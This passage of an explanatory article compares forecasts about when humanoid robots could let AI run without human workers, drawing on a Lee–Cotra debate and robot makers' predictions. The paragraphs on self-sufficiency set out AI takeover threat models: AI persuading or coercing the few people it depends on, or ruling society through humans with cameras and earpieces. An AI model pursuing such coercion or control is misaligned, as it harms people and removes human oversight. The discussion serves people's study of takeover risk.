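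The example is good evidence that a working robot can take a long time to spread, but weaker evidence about self-sufficiency. Delivering a sandwich earns very little, while chip factories can't keep up with demand. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested this gave companies a much stronger reason to automate the factories. Lee replied that replacing the staff would save some wages but might not produce many more chips, since the staff may not be the bottleneck. Cotra thinks the main benefit would be building new factories sooner.

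The number of robots matters almost as much as their quality. Lee says that once a good prototype exists, it could take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra says millions of bodies are needed. If production starts at 40,000 a year and doubles annually, companies will have made 10 million robots in total after 8 years, 100 million after about 11 and a billion after nearly 15. Cotra's ten years are therefore enough to build the millions she mentions but not Lee's 100 million, even if the two agree about how fast factories can grow.

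Those totals assume that the robots keep working. If each one lasted a week, a company making 10 million a year would have only about 190,000 working at any time. Lee accepts that manufacturers can predict fairly well how costs will fall as production grows. He thinks repairs are harder to predict, just as it was hard to predict how long Waymo would take to go from handling 99% of situations to 99.99%.

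Lee also expects people to keep a small share of most jobs. Specialised robots are usually cheaper and tougher than humanoids, so a company might automate 99% of a job and pay someone to carry parts or fix breakdowns. The remaining 1% would be spread across the world, at a mine in Chile or in a crawl space full of cables, so one small group of people couldn't do it all. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over these remaining tasks. She points out that AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because developers trained it on a broad range of text, and she expects physical tasks to follow the same pattern.

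Her analogy restates premise 2, which results from robot models only partly support. Cotra's forecast includes another route, in which superintelligent AI might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, so that good humanoids would never be needed. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks a new kind of technology might take decades to develop.

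Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every employee of the world's chip factories disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know settings and tricks specific to one machine. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work before then because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover the rest by reading and experimenting.

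The milestone matters for the risk of an AI takeover because an AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient could not keep running without the people who operate its power stations. Cotra thinks the danger could begin before self-sufficiency, so she would rather track how many people AI still depends on, which she guesses is now tens of millions. If that number fell to a few thousand, AI systems might persuade or coerce enough people to help them.

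Lee partly agrees. He thinks AI could run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those people. He expects this to require tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. If AI could run society this way, it could take control long before it could survive without people. So even if Lee is right about robots, people may have less than his 50 years to prevent a takeover.

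Cotra and Lee both say they would watch humanoid production, and Lee would also watch cost and ease of repair. Production has grown faster than many expected. China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) cites a Chinese ministry's count of more than 40,000 made in the first half of 2026, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025, and a forecast of over 100,000 for the year. That is about twice Counterpoint Research's estimate of shipments, perhaps because the ministry counts more kinds of robot or makers have not shipped everything they built. Neither figure shows how long the robots last, and Cotra's robot forecast can come true only if Lee is wrong about that.

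### Forecasts after Astra

Robot makers have their own milestone, the "ChatGPT moment", when a technical breakthrough suddenly makes robots useful to a wide public. Wang Xingxing, head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, brought his forecast forward after Astra's release. In August 2026 he predicted it would take two to ten years. In October, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, he said one or two years and suggested that a model such as GPT-7 might solve the problem directly. The article mentions only the upper end of his August range, ten years, which makes the change look larger than it was.

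It is reasonable to change one's mind because of Astra. TechRadar describes a test in which Stanford University's Movement Lab connected Astra to a Unitree robot and had it clean a kitchen it had never seen. Nobody had designed the model for that robot, and it had no training data from that kitchen. But a test in one kitchen can't show how often the robot would succeed in others, and Astra is only two months old, which gives little basis for predicting its successor.

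To pass Wang's test, robots must complete 80% of their tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, given only spoken or written commands. A robot could pass with an overall success rate of 64% (0.8 × 0.8) if it failed every task in the other 20% of places. Figure's humanoid already completes 56% of its tasks in unfamiliar homes, though it attempts only three kinds of chore. Since Wang doesn't specify the tasks, a company that chose easy ones might pass soon.

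He also has a clear commercial interest. Unitree is strongest in hardware, so a general model from OpenAI that could control any robot would make Unitree's machines far more valuable. Customers and investors are also more likely to buy now if they expect a breakthrough next year.

Gao Yang has nearly the opposite interest, because his company, Spirit AI, develops the software that controls robots. In AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), he expects robots to reach the equivalent of GPT-3 by mid-2027. A person could ask for something in ordinary language, and the robot would make a sensible attempt. The headline makes this sound like Wang's forecast, but OpenAI released GPT-3 more than two years before ChatGPT, and attempting a task is much easier than completing it 80% of the time.

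Gao agrees with Cotra that the brain is the weakest part of a robot. He reports 90% success at simple tasks in a carefully arranged living room, but says unfamiliar tasks and fine movements, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, remain difficult. He expects industrial uses to begin within one to two years and simple commercial services in about two years. He considers homes much harder than either.

| Forecaster | Expected date | What would have to happen |
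|---|---|---|
| Gao Yang, Spirit AI | Mid-2027 | Robots make sensible attempts at most spoken requests |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | 2027 or 2028 | Robots complete 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places |
| Wang He, Galbot | End of 2028 | The "ChatGPT moment", with 70–80% success on untrained tasks as the goal |
| *The Economist* | 2031–2041 | Hundreds of thousands of humanoids work in American homes |

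Wang He, founder of Galbot, made his forecast in July, before Astra's release, and based it on how quickly companies were collecting data. It is within a year or so of the two later forecasts, so Astra may have brought Wang Xingxing closer to what some of his competitors already believed.

*The Economist* gives the latest date because it forecasts adoption. According to Digi24, a Romanian news outlet, it expects the first hundreds of thousands of humanoids to reach American kitchens and laundry rooms within 5 to 15 years. Even half a million robots would serve fewer than one in 200 American households. It thinks homes will come before factories, hospitals and building sites, since household robots don't need to be as dangerously strong and few people will object to a machine that washes the dishes. Gao expects the reverse order because homes are so unpredictable.

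At the article's two-month doubling time, language models' control of robots would improve roughly a billionfold in five years. The article still forecasts most of the economic effects for the years and decades after the first robots enter homes.
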